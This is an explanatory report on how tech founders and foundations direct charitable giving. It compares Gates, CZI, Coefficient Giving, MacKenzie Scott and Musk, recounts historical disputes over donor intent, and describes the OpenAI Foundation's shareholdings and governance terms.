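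A more basic objection is that a binding promise lets a founder constrain a future self who may know more. Parfit's nobleman fears that wealth will corrupt him, but a founder's views could also change for good reasons. By 2035 a cofounder might have learned that an AI company needs money for safety work more urgently than any charity does. Critics would answer that a founder who just wanted to keep the shares might say the same thing, and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

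Pressure could also backfire, because other founders may decide to promise nothing if critics demand a contract for every public pledge. Sloan's account of the Giving Pledge suggests that its signers cared that the promise was moral, not legal. The Anthropic cofounders could test their own willingness to make a binding pledge by starting with a tenth of the promised shares, about 135 million between them, to be given within a year of the lockup's end.

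## How living tech founders direct their giving

Even a binding pledge would not determine who chooses the recipients. Who chooses differs among five operations that depend on living technology donors: the Gates Foundation; the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), which belongs to Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan; Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz fund; MacKenzie Scott's giving; and the Musk Foundation. All of these donors have signed the Giving Pledge, which lets them pick their own causes and methods.

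| | Who chooses causes | Who can say no | Pace | Main recent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | Bill Gates, with 2,215 staff | A board that cannot act without him | $8.5bn in 2025, 9.5% of its endowment | More money for AI tools |
| CZI | Zuckerberg and Chan | No known outsider | About $1bn a year | From schools and social causes to biology and AI |
| Coefficient Giving | Staff, within limits the donors set | Tuna and Moskovitz, over their own money | More than $8bn since 2014 | Donors left several small fields in 2024 |
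| MacKenzie Scott | Scott, with outside advisers | No known outsider | $7.2bn in 2025 | An open call for applicants |
| Musk Foundation | Elon Musk | Two other directors, both from his family office | Nearly $400m in 2025, 2.5% of its assets | Most money now goes to his own school project |

### Who can overrule the founder

The Gates Foundation has the most formal checks. Its trustees were Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett until Buffett resigned in June 2021. Devex reported that his resignation left the other two, who were divorcing, as the only trustees. In January 2022 the Gates Foundation (2022) announced four more board members, including its chief executive, Mark Suzman.

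The Gates Foundation's board now has eight members. Under the foundation's *Board Governing Principles*, the board approves the budget and can hire or dismiss the chief executive, but every majority must include Gates, the chair. With all eight present, he needs four other votes to pass a budget, so the other members can block one but can't pass one without him. He also appoints the independent members, for terms of up to three years, and can change the rules himself. Gates is also the trustee of the separate trust that holds the endowment, and the board has no authority over that trust.

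The other four donors face weaker checks or none. Zuckerberg and Chan own CZI, a philanthropic LLC. Scott has advisers but no known board that must approve her gifts. Coefficient's staff research and recommend grants, but most of the money comes from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. The couple can decline to fund the grants that staff recommend.

### When the founder's interests change

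Zuckerberg and Chan have changed direction most sharply. They founded the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) in 2015 to work on education, disease and stronger communities, and later took up housing, immigration and criminal justice. In 2021 CZI gave outside groups $350 million to take over its criminal justice work and $100 million to take over its immigration work. In February 2025 it ended its diversity programme and its social advocacy funding, weeks after assuring staff that it would not follow Zuckerberg's company, Meta, in dropping such work. That November the couple said most of their giving would go to Biohub, their network of biology research institutes, which builds AI models of cells.

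The change hurt some recipients badly. In 2016 Chan cofounded the Primary School, a free school for low-income families in East Palo Alto, California. The school, which had more than 400 pupils and relied heavily on CZI, told parents in April 2025 that it would close in the summer of 2026. CZI promised $50 million over five years to the surrounding communities, but families still had to find new schools. The criminal justice groups fared better because they received several years of funding when CZI handed over the work.

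Being an LLC made parts of this change easier, because CZI could absorb an AI company, EvolutionaryScale, and run a large computing cluster without a foundation's limits on business holdings. But a private foundation could also have stopped funding the school. The founders' interests explain the choice of biology better than the legal form does. Chan is a paediatrician, and years earlier the couple had set the goal of curing, preventing or managing all disease by 2100.

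Coefficient Giving tries to make the choice of causes less personal. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff compare problems by importance (how much harm a problem does), neglectedness (how little others spend on it) and tractability (how much progress extra money could buy). A disease that kills 100,000 people a year could therefore rank above one that kills a million if governments already spend billions on the second.

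The donors can still override the method. In June 2024 Tuna and Moskovitz decided to leave several fields that staff had been funding, including wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, and possible AI consciousness. Together these made up less than 5% of annual grantmaking. Explaining the decision online, Moskovitz cited his limited energy for defending a wide range of causes and did not argue that staff had misjudged the evidence.

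Coefficient can provide much of a small field's income with a small share of its budget. Wild Animal Initiative, a research charity, worked in one of the abandoned fields. Its director, Cameron Meyer Shorb, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expects midsize donors to matter more in future and has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

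Coefficient's spending can also vary widely within a cause it continues to support, so a research-led method can still leave charities with unpredictable income. It gave GiveWell's recommended charities $350 million in 2022 but planned only $100 million a year for the next three years. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected much more money for such work in future.

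Since 2024 Coefficient has tried harder to attract donors other than Good Ventures. It directed more than $100 million from them in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. Donors can now join a shared fund for a single cause, such as lead poisoning. A field that gets more of its money from these other donors would be harmed less if Tuna and Moskovitz stopped funding it.

### The Gates divorce and Buffett's exit

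The Gates divorce at first brought the foundation more money. In July 2021 the couple committed a further $15 billion to an endowment of roughly $50 billion, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported. They also agreed that French Gates would resign if, after two years, they could not work together. Gates would then fund her separate giving from his own fortune, according to Fox Business' *Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation outlines leadership contingency plan amid divorce*.

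Melinda French Gates left the Gates Foundation in June 2024, and Bill Gates agreed to provide $12.5 billion for her own giving. The money came from his fortune, not the foundation's endowment, so he had less left for later gifts. French Gates soon promised $1 billion over two years for women and families, including money for groups that defend abortion rights in the United States. The Gates Foundation had chosen not to fund abortion, so her departure gave that cause a major donor it probably would not have had otherwise.

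Buffett's departure cost the Gates Foundation more. He had given it $47.9 billion by the end of 2025, compared with $63.9 billion from Gates and French Gates, according to its *Foundation Fact Sheet*. His last yearly gift, $4.6 billion, equalled 54% of what the foundation spent on charitable work in 2025.

The foundation can absorb the loss for now. Its endowment stood at $92 billion in June 2026. If that money earned 6% a year, the foundation could spend about $8.1 billion a year until it closes at the end of 2045, slightly less than the $8.47 billion it spent in 2025. But inflation would reduce what that sum could buy, and any growth now depends almost entirely on Gates. Grantees have lost the protection of a second large donor, although they have not had an immediate cut.

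The Gates Foundation's causes have changed more gradually than its donors have. In September 2026 it committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). That is about 6% of its spending at the 2025 rate, and it mostly supports fields where the foundation already worked.

### Scott and Musk: few staff, opposite results

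MacKenzie Scott gave away almost as much in 2025 as the Gates Foundation spent, but she doesn't have a comparable staff. She has relied on consultants, notably the Bridgespan Group, to research charities quietly. Most recipients don't apply, and they can usually spend the money on whatever they need. She tends to pay up front, so a charity doesn't lose a promised instalment if her interests change.

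In 2023 MacKenzie Scott gave others more say in which groups she funded. Lever for Change, a nonprofit that runs funding competitions, invited small community groups to apply for $1 million each, and more than 6,300 did. Applicants scored one another's entries, and a panel of outside experts then reviewed the best. Scott had planned to give $250 million but gave $640 million to 361 groups. That amount is only about 2.5% of the $26 billion she has given since 2019.

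The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a research group that has received money from MacKenzie Scott, followed recipients of her gifts for three years. The median gift was $5 million, far more than a typical foundation grant. Most recipients said the money had strengthened their finances and let them expand or improve their work, and few reported the sudden funding gap that some critics had predicted. These findings weaken the claim that charities can't handle large unrestricted gifts. They don't show how much more good the charities did, because the study relied largely on recipients' own accounts, and recipients have little reason to criticise a donor who might give again.

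The Musk Foundation has almost no staff, and Musk reported working about an hour a week for it (Tronco 2026, *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*). In 2025 the foundation gave away nearly $400 million, down from a record $474 million in 2024, while its assets grew by more than $1 billion to about $16 billion.

More than $310 million of the 2025 money went to The Foundation, a nonprofit that Musk set up to run a school in Bastrop, Texas, and eventually a university. Another $20 million went to a donor-advised fund that he has advisory control over. Together, the two received more than 80% of the year's giving. At least $15 million of the rest went to health and anti-poverty groups in Memphis, where his AI company xAI runs its Colossus data centres.

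The school project has spent little of what it has received. In the year to June 2025 it received Tesla shares worth $407 million, sold none of them and spent $767,579, according to Novaknown's *The World's Richest Man Gives Away Less Than You Do* (2026). A new school may need several years to build a campus, but so far the money has moved from one Musk charity to another without paying for much teaching.

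The Economist found that the foundation had fallen short of the 5% payout rule for several years and still owed about $400 million at the end of 2024, according to *马斯克捐了4亿美元，3.1亿进了自家* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. The tax rules apply new grants to old debt first, so the 2025 grants would have covered little more than the 2024 debt. The foundation would then have until the end of 2026 to pay out the roughly $750 million due for 2025, nearly twice what it gave that year.

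Musk probably gives slowly because he doubts that charity does much good. *La falsa beneficenza di Elon Musk* (The Economist, 2026) describes him as a critic of philanthropy who sees his companies as his main contribution to humanity. Lack of staff is a weaker explanation, since Scott also lacks a large staff and gave 18 times as much as Musk in 2025. Legal form doesn't explain the slow pace, because Gates also uses a private foundation and pays out at nearly four times Musk's rate.

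### Do professional staff restrain a founder?

Defenders of large foundations argue that expert staff protect a donor from bad ideas and bad company. The Gates Foundation's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein are the best-documented test of that claim. WilmerHale (2026), a law firm the foundation hired, conducted more than 50 interviews with current and former personnel and identified about 30 meetings between Epstein and ten foundation leaders and staff, including Gates, from 2011 to 2014.

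Several of the meetings concerned a donor-advised fund that Epstein proposed for global health. Staff working on the idea warned several times about his conviction, and their concerns reached Gates, who already knew of the conviction. The work continued for three years and stopped only after a breakfast at Epstein's home in December 2014, when Gates and his staff realised that Epstein had misrepresented how willing his guests were to give.

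Gates also asked staff to fund the International Peace Institute, a nonprofit whose president he had met through Epstein. Staff vetted the institute and signed a grant agreement seven months after Gates saw its presentation on polio. The vetting may have been sound, but the idea for the grant came from Gates's social contacts rather than a staff search for the best polio work.

Pollard (2026) reported in *The Gates Foundation met with Epstein about 30 times despite staff concerns* that WilmerHale could not see Gates's personal communications and that the foundation published only a three-page summary of the review. The evidence still shows that repeated staff warnings did not stop Gates. Under new rules, the chief executive can review risky projects that Gates introduces and take them to the board. This gives staff a clearer way to object, but the board still can't reach a decision without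 Gates.

Buffett had a stronger way to object because he could stop giving. He withheld his 2026 gift while he waited for the review, then dropped the foundation a week before the summary came out. Lake (2026) noted in *Warren Buffett called Bill Gates’ Epstein ties ‘distasteful’* that his reasons are not clear-cut, since he also said that his children were ready to distribute his wealth.

At CZI and Coefficient, staff likewise failed to prevent changes that the founders wanted. But these cases probably make staff look weaker than they are, because outsiders rarely hear when a founder drops a bad idea after staff warn against it. Staff also choose most of the individual grants, since no founder can assess thousands of them. Gates may decide that the foundation will fight polio, while his staff decide which laboratories and vaccination campaigns to fund. Staff have much less power over which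 causes a founder continues to support.

### Which model AI donors resemble

Anthropic's cofounders have the closest personal ties to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that OpenAI researcher Dario Amodei was one of its technical advisers. He also shared a house with Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The couple later married, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Jared Kaplan has described comparing charitable causes with Dario Amodei as a student, which fits Coefficient Giving's research-led approach.

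Because of these ties, the cofounders will probably hear Coefficient's advice, but all seven may not take it. At least one of them reportedly plans a gift to Trump Accounts, which would be an unusual choice under Coefficient's criteria. None of the seven appears to have built a large grantmaking staff. If they start giving in 2027 without one, they may give more like Scott, relying on a few trusted advisers and making large gifts to existing charities.

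Sam Altman's best-known philanthropic project is closer to CZI's approach, because he backed his own organisation to pursue a question that interested him. OpenResearch, a nonprofit he started and helped fund, gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years to study the effects of cash.

Anthropic's employees don't fit any of the five models well. At roughly $95 a share, their pledges and the company match total $76 billion. That averages nearly $29 million per participant, although early staff account for most of the total. Someone with $29 million to give could hire a researcher, but at $200,000 a year, the salary alone would take 7% of the money over a decade. Most will find it cheaper to share advice through GiveWell, Coefficient's funds or well-informed colleagues.

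Even with many donors, power over giving could become concentrated if they share an adviser. If donors holding half of the $76 billion followed one adviser, that adviser would direct $38 billion, nearly five times what Coefficient has directed since 2014. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects his organisation to grow but said in a public discussion in July 2026, "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role." Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the AI listings to shift philanthropy's centre towards Silicon Valley, where many of these donors already know one another.

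Having many donors would still protect a charity from one person's change of mind. If 100 employees give equal amounts and one stops, the charity loses 1% of that income. By contrast, a single couple's decision in 2024 ended Good Ventures' support for whole fields. The protection would disappear if all 100 employees were following the same adviser's recommendation and the adviser withdrew it.

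## Who controls a foundation after its founder

Bill Gates can block his foundation's board while he chairs it. When a founder dies, that power passes to people who may want different things. Critics often call the result "capture", but they have used the word for very different events, including some the founder clearly allowed.

### What counts as capture

Foundation capture occurs when control of a foundation's money passes to people who use it for ends other than its stated purpose or its donor's intent. Donor intent is what the giver wanted the money used for, as written down or otherwise shown. Three questions test a claim of capture:

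1. What limit did the donor set, in a charter, will or gift agreement, or through other clear evidence?
2. Who has gained power over the money since?
3. Have they used it outside the limit?

Trustees capture a foundation when they redirect its money against the donor's written wishes, even if they mean well and break no law. For example, they might persuade a court to let them move money from the rich town the donor named to a poor one. Switching from funding hospitals to funding civil rights lawyers is not capture if the charter is broad enough to allow both. Nor is it capture to replace a purpose that has become impossible, since few donors would want their money to sit idle.

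| Possible captor | Source of power | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | They vote on grants and often choose their successors | Four San Francisco trustees voted to spend outside the county a donor had named |
| Staff | They shape the proposals that trustees see | Henry Ford II complained that Ford's staff had turned inward |
| Family | Heirs hold board seats or go to court | John MacArthur's son sued his fellow directors |
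| The company | Its executives sit on the board | Insurance executives helped run the early MacArthur Foundation |
| The state | Courts can replace trustees, and Congress can change the rules | A California court appointed a new trustee for the Buck Trust |
| The recipient | It holds seats on the body that funds it | Princeton had four of the Robertson Foundation's seven seats |

### Broad charters: Ford and MacArthur

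Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter covered "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", according to Ford and Walker in *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended*. *This Day In History* explains that new taxes on large estates gave the family a strong reason to create it. By leaving non-voting shares to the foundation, the Fords could avoid most of the tax and still run the company. *Time* reported that in the 1950s the foundation had 3,089,908 non-voting shares, while five family members controlled the company with 172,645 voting shares.

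The Ford family gave up control of the Ford Foundation but kept tight control of the company. Edsel's eldest son, Henry Ford II, took charge of the foundation in 1943 and signed away the family's control in 1948, according to the historian Martin Morse Wooster in Capital Research Center's *Joel Fleishman Muddies the Waters of Philanthropic History* (2018). He and his brother later held two votes on a board of 16. He told a congressional committee in 1952 that with so much money at stake, it would "hardly be right for one family to have the decision". He also appointed the committee that drew up the foundation's programme. The committee's 1949 plan, which Transatlantic Perspectives' *Gaither Report* reproduces in part, favoured social science, equal access to education and academic exchange.

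The foundation then sold much of its Ford stock to diversify its investments. The New York Stock Exchange would not list nonvoting shares, so the family had to share control of the company. The trustees' finance committee met almost 20 times in 1954 to work out terms, according to Financial History (2017). Time's *The Ford Family Sells* reported that the family gave up 60% of the votes under the final plan. In return, the family received an extra 1.74% of the company, worth nearly $60 million on paper. The foundation bore most of that cost because it was by far the largest other owner. The sale took place in January 1956, and Henry Ford II stepped down as the foundation's chairman that May.

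Henry Ford II stayed on the board for another 20 years and grew unhappy. In 1973 the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, refused to help Detroit's Henry Ford Hospital, a favourite cause of the first Henry Ford, because the foundation did not fund hospitals. Another trustee changed Bundy's mind, and the hospital received $100 million. Ford resigned in December 1976. In his letter he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and asked the trustees to consider how it could strengthen the economic system that had paid for it. He also complained that it spread its reduced income over too many fields and that its staff resisted outside ideas, though he praised its "magnificent record of achievement". Stars and Stripes (1977) reported that the staff discussed the letter widely but changed little, and that many thought he should have stayed to press his case.

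The sentence about capitalism made the front page of The New York Times. The historian Benjamin Soskis, in Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*, describes Henry Ford II's resignation as an origin story for conservative philanthropy. Joel Fleishman, a Duke University law professor, disputes that story in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation* (2018). He argues that the foundation could not have departed from donor intent because nobody had written any down.

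Fleishman is right on the main point. The charter's phrase "the public welfare" rules out very little, and Henry Ford II handed over control himself. The first Henry Ford did not write the hospital into the charter, though it is the best evidence for the other side because it shows what he cared about. Henry Ford II mostly blamed himself. "I was young, inexperienced, and stupid," he said in a 1980s recording quoted in Capital Research Center's *Ford Abandons Detroit*. He had told a reporter in 1978 that he wished he had given a third of the money to the hospital and a third to the family's museums. His remarks are strong evidence of regret, but most of the fortune came from his father and grandfather.

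John D. MacArthur, who made his money in insurance and Florida land, left his trustees even more freedom. He told them "you guys will have to figure out what to do with it", according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Our History*. The 1970 founding papers list only the standard charitable purposes from tax law, as Classic Chicago Magazine notes. In a 1976 interview that InfluenceWatch quotes, MacArthur said he had seen too many people, including Henry Ford, try to run their estates from the grave.

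After John D. MacArthur died in 1978, his company and his family both tried to steer the foundation. Wernick's *The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation* describes a first board made up mostly of his business associates, along with his wife and his son Roderick. Under the 20% limit on business holdings, the board had five years to sell his insurance company, Bankers Life. Roderick wanted a quick sale. He accused other directors of conflicts of interest and sued several, alleging that they had mismanaged the assets and paid themselves excessive fees. He also wanted to spend 80% of the grant budget on unconditional gifts to talented individuals. The other directors agreed to a smaller version, now known as the "genius grants".

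In 1979 the board added seven outsiders, including Jonas Salk, who developed a polio vaccine. It sold Bankers Life in 1984 for $482 million. Shortly before he died that year, Roderick dropped a lawsuit seeking to liquidate the foundation.

Philanthropy Roundtable's *MacArthur's Money Moves Left* presents this as a battle for control that MacArthur's son Roderick won, after which the money went to left-of-centre causes. His victory was less clear in Wernick's account, because the board cut back his main idea and brought in seven people from outside the business. MacArthur was a conservative who would probably have disliked many of the later grants, but he knowingly left the choice to others. Roderick's charge that directors paid themselves excessive fees was more serious. If they did, they captured that money even under so broad a charter, because excessive fees serve no charitable purpose.

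### Narrow gifts: Buck and Robertson

Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, north of San Francisco, made five wills between 1961 and 1973, each restricting her charitable bequest to the county. The bequest was mostly oil shares and was worth $7.6 million when she died in 1975 (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, *The San Francisco Foundation*, 1998). In 1979 Shell bought the oil company, which raised the bequest's value to $253 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which now hosts Anthropic's local donor-advised fund, served five counties but had to spend all the money in Marin, one of the richest counties in America.

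*The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes two ways the foundation could change the terms. Its own rules gave it a "variance power" to change a gift's purpose without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 four committee members voted for a change, two voted against and one abstained. The foundation therefore asked a court to apply *cy pres* (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a doctrine that lets a judge redirect a charitable gift if its purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable.

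Spending the money in Marin was plainly legal and possible, so the case depended on the meaning of "impracticable". The foundation argued that the word covered a gift that would do much more good elsewhere. Its own records weakened its position. In January 1983 its director, Martin Paley, had written that worthwhile requests from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would do so for at least five years. A consultant had also told the foundation that no level of giving was likely to meet all of a community's needs.

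The trial began in February 1986, and Judge Homer Thompson soon excluded evidence about needs in other counties. The foundation could still try to show that its Marin grants were inefficient, so its staff testified against charities they had praised for years. The charities were furious. In July the foundation dropped its petition and asked to resign as trustee. Some groups that wanted money for other counties continued the case, so Thompson still had to rule. He found that *cy pres* did not apply and that Buck had meant the money for Marin "irrespective of its value". The trust paid more than $12 million in legal fees, which was more than the bequest was worth when Buck died.

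Judged by the three questions above, this was an attempted capture by trustees who wanted to help poorer people. They had a reasonable argument. The Yale law professor John Simon called the oil windfall a "posthumous surprise" and doubted that Buck would have wanted so much money to stay in one county. But the foundation knew the new value when it accepted the money. Dale also points out that nobody appealed, so a case widely regarded as a landmark left the law unchanged.

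The restriction has proved less wasteful than critics feared. The money must be spent in Marin, but people elsewhere can benefit from it. They may benefit, for example, from the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, one of three major projects the court later designated. The new trustee has granted more than $1 billion in the county and still holds more than $1 billion, according to the Marin Community Foundation's *Our History*.

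The donors behind the Robertson dispute had kept a formal say in how Princeton University spent their gift. In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P grocery fortune, gave $35 million to train graduate students at Princeton's school of public affairs for public service. A separate foundation held the money, with four directors from Princeton and three from the family. According to Ollwerther's *Robertson lawsuit settled*, Marie's husband, Charles, presided over the foundation's board until shortly before he died in 1981.

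Their son William and three relatives sued in 2002. They argued that Princeton had neglected the goal of preparing students for federal government work and had spent $22 million on buildings without the board's approval. William also opposed letting the university's investment company manage the endowment. Princeton's president, Shirley Tilghman, replied that William had begun to "reinterpret" his father's intent.

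The two sides settled in December 2008, a month before the trial was due to start. The endowment paid for almost everything:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| The family's legal costs | $40m |
| A new charity, designated by the family, for students entering government | $50m, plus about $10m in interest |
| Princeton's legal costs, beyond the $16m its insurer paid | About $25m |
| Total from the endowment | About $125m |

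That was up to 18% of a fund then worth at least $700 million. Legal costs on both sides came to about $81 million, more than twice the original gift without adjusting for inflation.

Both sides claimed success. Princeton's lawyer said the settlement cost at least seven times less than the family had ever demanded, while William Robertson called the terms "more than a slap on the wrist". The settlement dissolved the joint foundation, so the heirs, who had sued to enforce their parents' wishes, lost their seats and their say over most of the money. Princeton University's *Understanding the Robertson v. Princeton settlement* (2008) confirms that the university now has sole control of the spending. No court decided whether Princeton had broken its promise.

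### Olin's answer to Ford

MacArthur and John M. Olin, a chemical and munitions manufacturer, drew opposite lessons from the Fords. Olin wanted his foundation to defend free enterprise, partly because armed students had occupied a building at Cornell, his old university, in 1969. James Piereson, the foundation's executive director, wrote for the Philanthropy Roundtable that Henry Ford II's resignation convinced Olin that people who did not share his principles would eventually take over his foundation, since a takeover could happen anywhere if it could happen at Ford with a family member still on the board.

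Olin told his trustees to spend all the money within their working lives. He chose business associates who knew his views, most of them about a generation younger than he was. The foundation's president was William Simon, a former Treasury secretary who also joined MacArthur's board in 1979. Henry Ford II's resignation from the Ford Foundation's board was one of Olin's reasons for closing his own foundation. He also admired Julius Rosenwald, an earlier donor who thought foundations should not long outlive their founders, and he wanted to influence the debates of his own time.

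The plan kept the foundation loyal, but it did not close until 2005, 23 years after Olin's death. He left it about $50 million immediately and a similar amount to his wife, which would pass to the foundation when she died. The trustees could not plan the closure until that second bequest, by then worth $100 million, arrived after her death in 1993. Piereson admitted that as the closing date approached, the foundation became reluctant to start new programmes and had to resist making large gifts just to use up the money.

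### The argument over donor intent

Donor-intent advocates regard cases like these as broken promises, because a founder who gives away a fortune relies on others to respect the terms and cannot object once dead. The advocates also fear that breaking one donor's terms will deter future donors. Most of their best-known examples concern conservatives' fortunes that later paid for liberal causes, which Simon called "this absurd financing of one's philosophical enemies". Wooster concludes that founders should set a date for their foundations to close, because perpetual foundations come under the control of strangers "with very few exceptions".

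Their opponents worry more about the "dead hand", the control that donors keep after death, when they can no longer learn anything. Charitable trusts are already exempt from the rule against perpetuities, which traditionally stopped people from tying up family property for ever, as CALI's *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts* explains. *Beyond Donor Intent* proposes that when a charitable purpose stops being practicable, courts should ask what a reasonable donor would want instead of guessing at the actual donor's wishes. The proposal would not have redirected the Buck money, because spending it in Marin remained practicable.

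Fleishman worries instead that exaggerated stories about Ford are pushing donors to close their foundations, which could leave America without institutions able to back important work for generations.

Some critics object on democratic grounds to the power of foundations, whoever holds it. The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in his 2018 book *Just Giving* that large foundations let private people exercise public power with a tax subsidy and little accountability. Voters cannot remove the donor or the trustees who take over after the donor's death. Reich does not want to abolish foundations, and he defends those that fund long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid.

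Congressman Carroll Reece made a similar case from the right in the 1950s. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that the taxpayers' "great sacrifices" gave Congress a right to examine how foundations behaved. But his committee also investigated foundations for subversion, which shows the risk of political control. Public oversight of money and self-dealing is easier to defend than letting politicians choose which causes foundations support.

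None of the three camps can show how common capture is. The Ford, MacArthur, Buck and Robertson cases became famous because people fought over them, and Olin acted because of one of those fights. A foundation that follows its founder's wishes for 80 years attracts little attention. Fleishman writes that many of the largest foundations have stayed faithful, which contradicts Wooster, but neither gives a count. A researcher could produce one by drawing a random sample of foundations whose founders have died and comparing their grants with their founding documents. But many charters are probably as broad as Ford's, so the study might find few captures because the founders had set few limits.

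There is just as little evidence on whether loosening donors' terms deters later giving. In 1987 Dale knew of no data on the question and suggested looking at Britain, which had made such terms much easier to change in 1960. Tilghman said that Princeton's annual fund had grown during the Robertson lawsuit, but that tells us little about large restricted gifts, because alumni who give to an annual fund seldom set detailed terms.

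### What a founder can choose

A broad purpose lets trustees respond to problems the founder never imagined, but leaves heirs and courts almost nothing to enforce. The phrase "philanthropic causes" in the Anthropic cofounders' pledge is even vaguer than Ford's charter. If a cofounder set up a foundation with that phrase as its purpose, later trustees could spend the money on nearly anything charitable without departing from that purpose. A cofounder who wants the money to fund AI safety after their death has to put that in writing.

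**A narrow purpose** is enforceable but can become too small for the money. Shares in an AI company could rise as Buck's oil shares did, leaving a foundation for one small research field with far more than the field can use. The founder can plan for this by reserving a fixed sum for the field and naming a second purpose for the rest, or by stating that the foundation must keep to the field however large it grows. The Robertson gift shows that a narrow purpose also needs a measurable target. If the agreement had set a minimum share of graduates entering government, both sides could have checked each year whether it was met.

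Family trustees may know what the founder wanted, but the Fords gave up their majority, Roderick MacArthur sued his colleagues and the Robertsons never had enough votes to win. Outside trustees bring wider experience and may feel less bound by the donor's wishes, as the San Francisco vote showed. Olin's choice of younger associates worked because the foundation closed before people he didn't know had replaced them all. A cofounder in their thirties may not be able to do the same, since people a generation younger may still be children.

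**A closing date** limits how long anyone has to take control of the money. It also rules out work that takes longer, and the foundation may close later than planned if part of the fortune arrives late. The Olin foundation had to wait for the estate of Olin's wife, and a foundation could face the same delay if its founder's spouse keeps half the shares.

**The right to sue** matters because a written limit has little effect if nobody enforces it. State attorneys general usually enforce these limits, but their views can change. In 1980, California's attorney general suggested that Marin might run out of good uses for the Buck money, but later opposed the San Francisco Foundation when it went to court. Heirs may care more, but the Robertsons' lawsuit lasted six years and used up money meant for students. As with a pledge contract, a founder can instead give an independent charity a reason to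 sue by leaving it the fund if the trustees break the limit. But that charity would also gain from claiming a breach that hadn't happened.

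## Charitable funds tied to AI companies

The Ford Foundation sold its shares in Ford Motor Company and became independent of it. The two largest charitable funds in the AI industry are still closely tied to their companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and owns about a quarter of the company. The Public Benefit Fund belongs to Anthropic. Both funds hold nearly all their wealth in company stock, and people who oversee the companies also have the most influence over how the money is used.

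### $167 billion in shares, $41 million in grants

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and later ran its business through a subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the company. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), a statement by the chair of OpenAI's board, put the value of that stake at about $130 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone, which OpenAI described at the time as a more than tenfold rise in the share price after 15 years.

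OpenAI's foundation started 2025 with about $14 million. On December 31 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, more than any other American charity had. These figures come from the foundation's first tax filing since the change, which The New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes.

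The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. That comparison is a little unfair because the foundation had owned its stake in OpenAI for only two months by then. Almost all the money was in one round of $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

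In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation pledged at least $1 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report. The commitments equal 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025.

The OpenAI Foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for defences against the harms of AI. It set no deadline, and at $1 billion a year the promise would take 25 years to keep. The $25 billion equals 15% of the foundation's assets. Its website now lists a third programme, for civil society and philanthropy.

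The foundation has some excuse for starting slowly. OpenAI's nonprofit had one employee in 2024, according to its tax return. It also can't pay grants in shares that few recipients could sell. The shares may soon become easier to sell, as OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, Inside Philanthropy reported.

No law requires OpenAI's nonprofit foundation to spend its money quickly. US tax law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for another category, most often by drawing enough of its support from the public. That test depends on where a charity's support comes from, not on how much it owns, so a public charity can become very rich without changing category. OpenAI's nonprofit files its returns as a public charity. If it were a private foundation, the 5% rule would require it to pay out about $8.4 billion a year, and the limit on business holdings would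 prevent it from keeping control of OpenAI for long.

### How the foundation controls OpenAI

The foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its 26% stake. Class N gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation's board can also remove them, although Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, notes that this right is not exclusive. The company also needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell itself or issue other stock that carries a vote on directors.

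OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the restructuring, because they police charitable assets in the states where the nonprofit operates and is incorporated. Both obtained concessions. Delaware's included advance notice of major governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out that state's terms in full. The main ones are:

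- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, one more director had to serve on the foundation's board alone.
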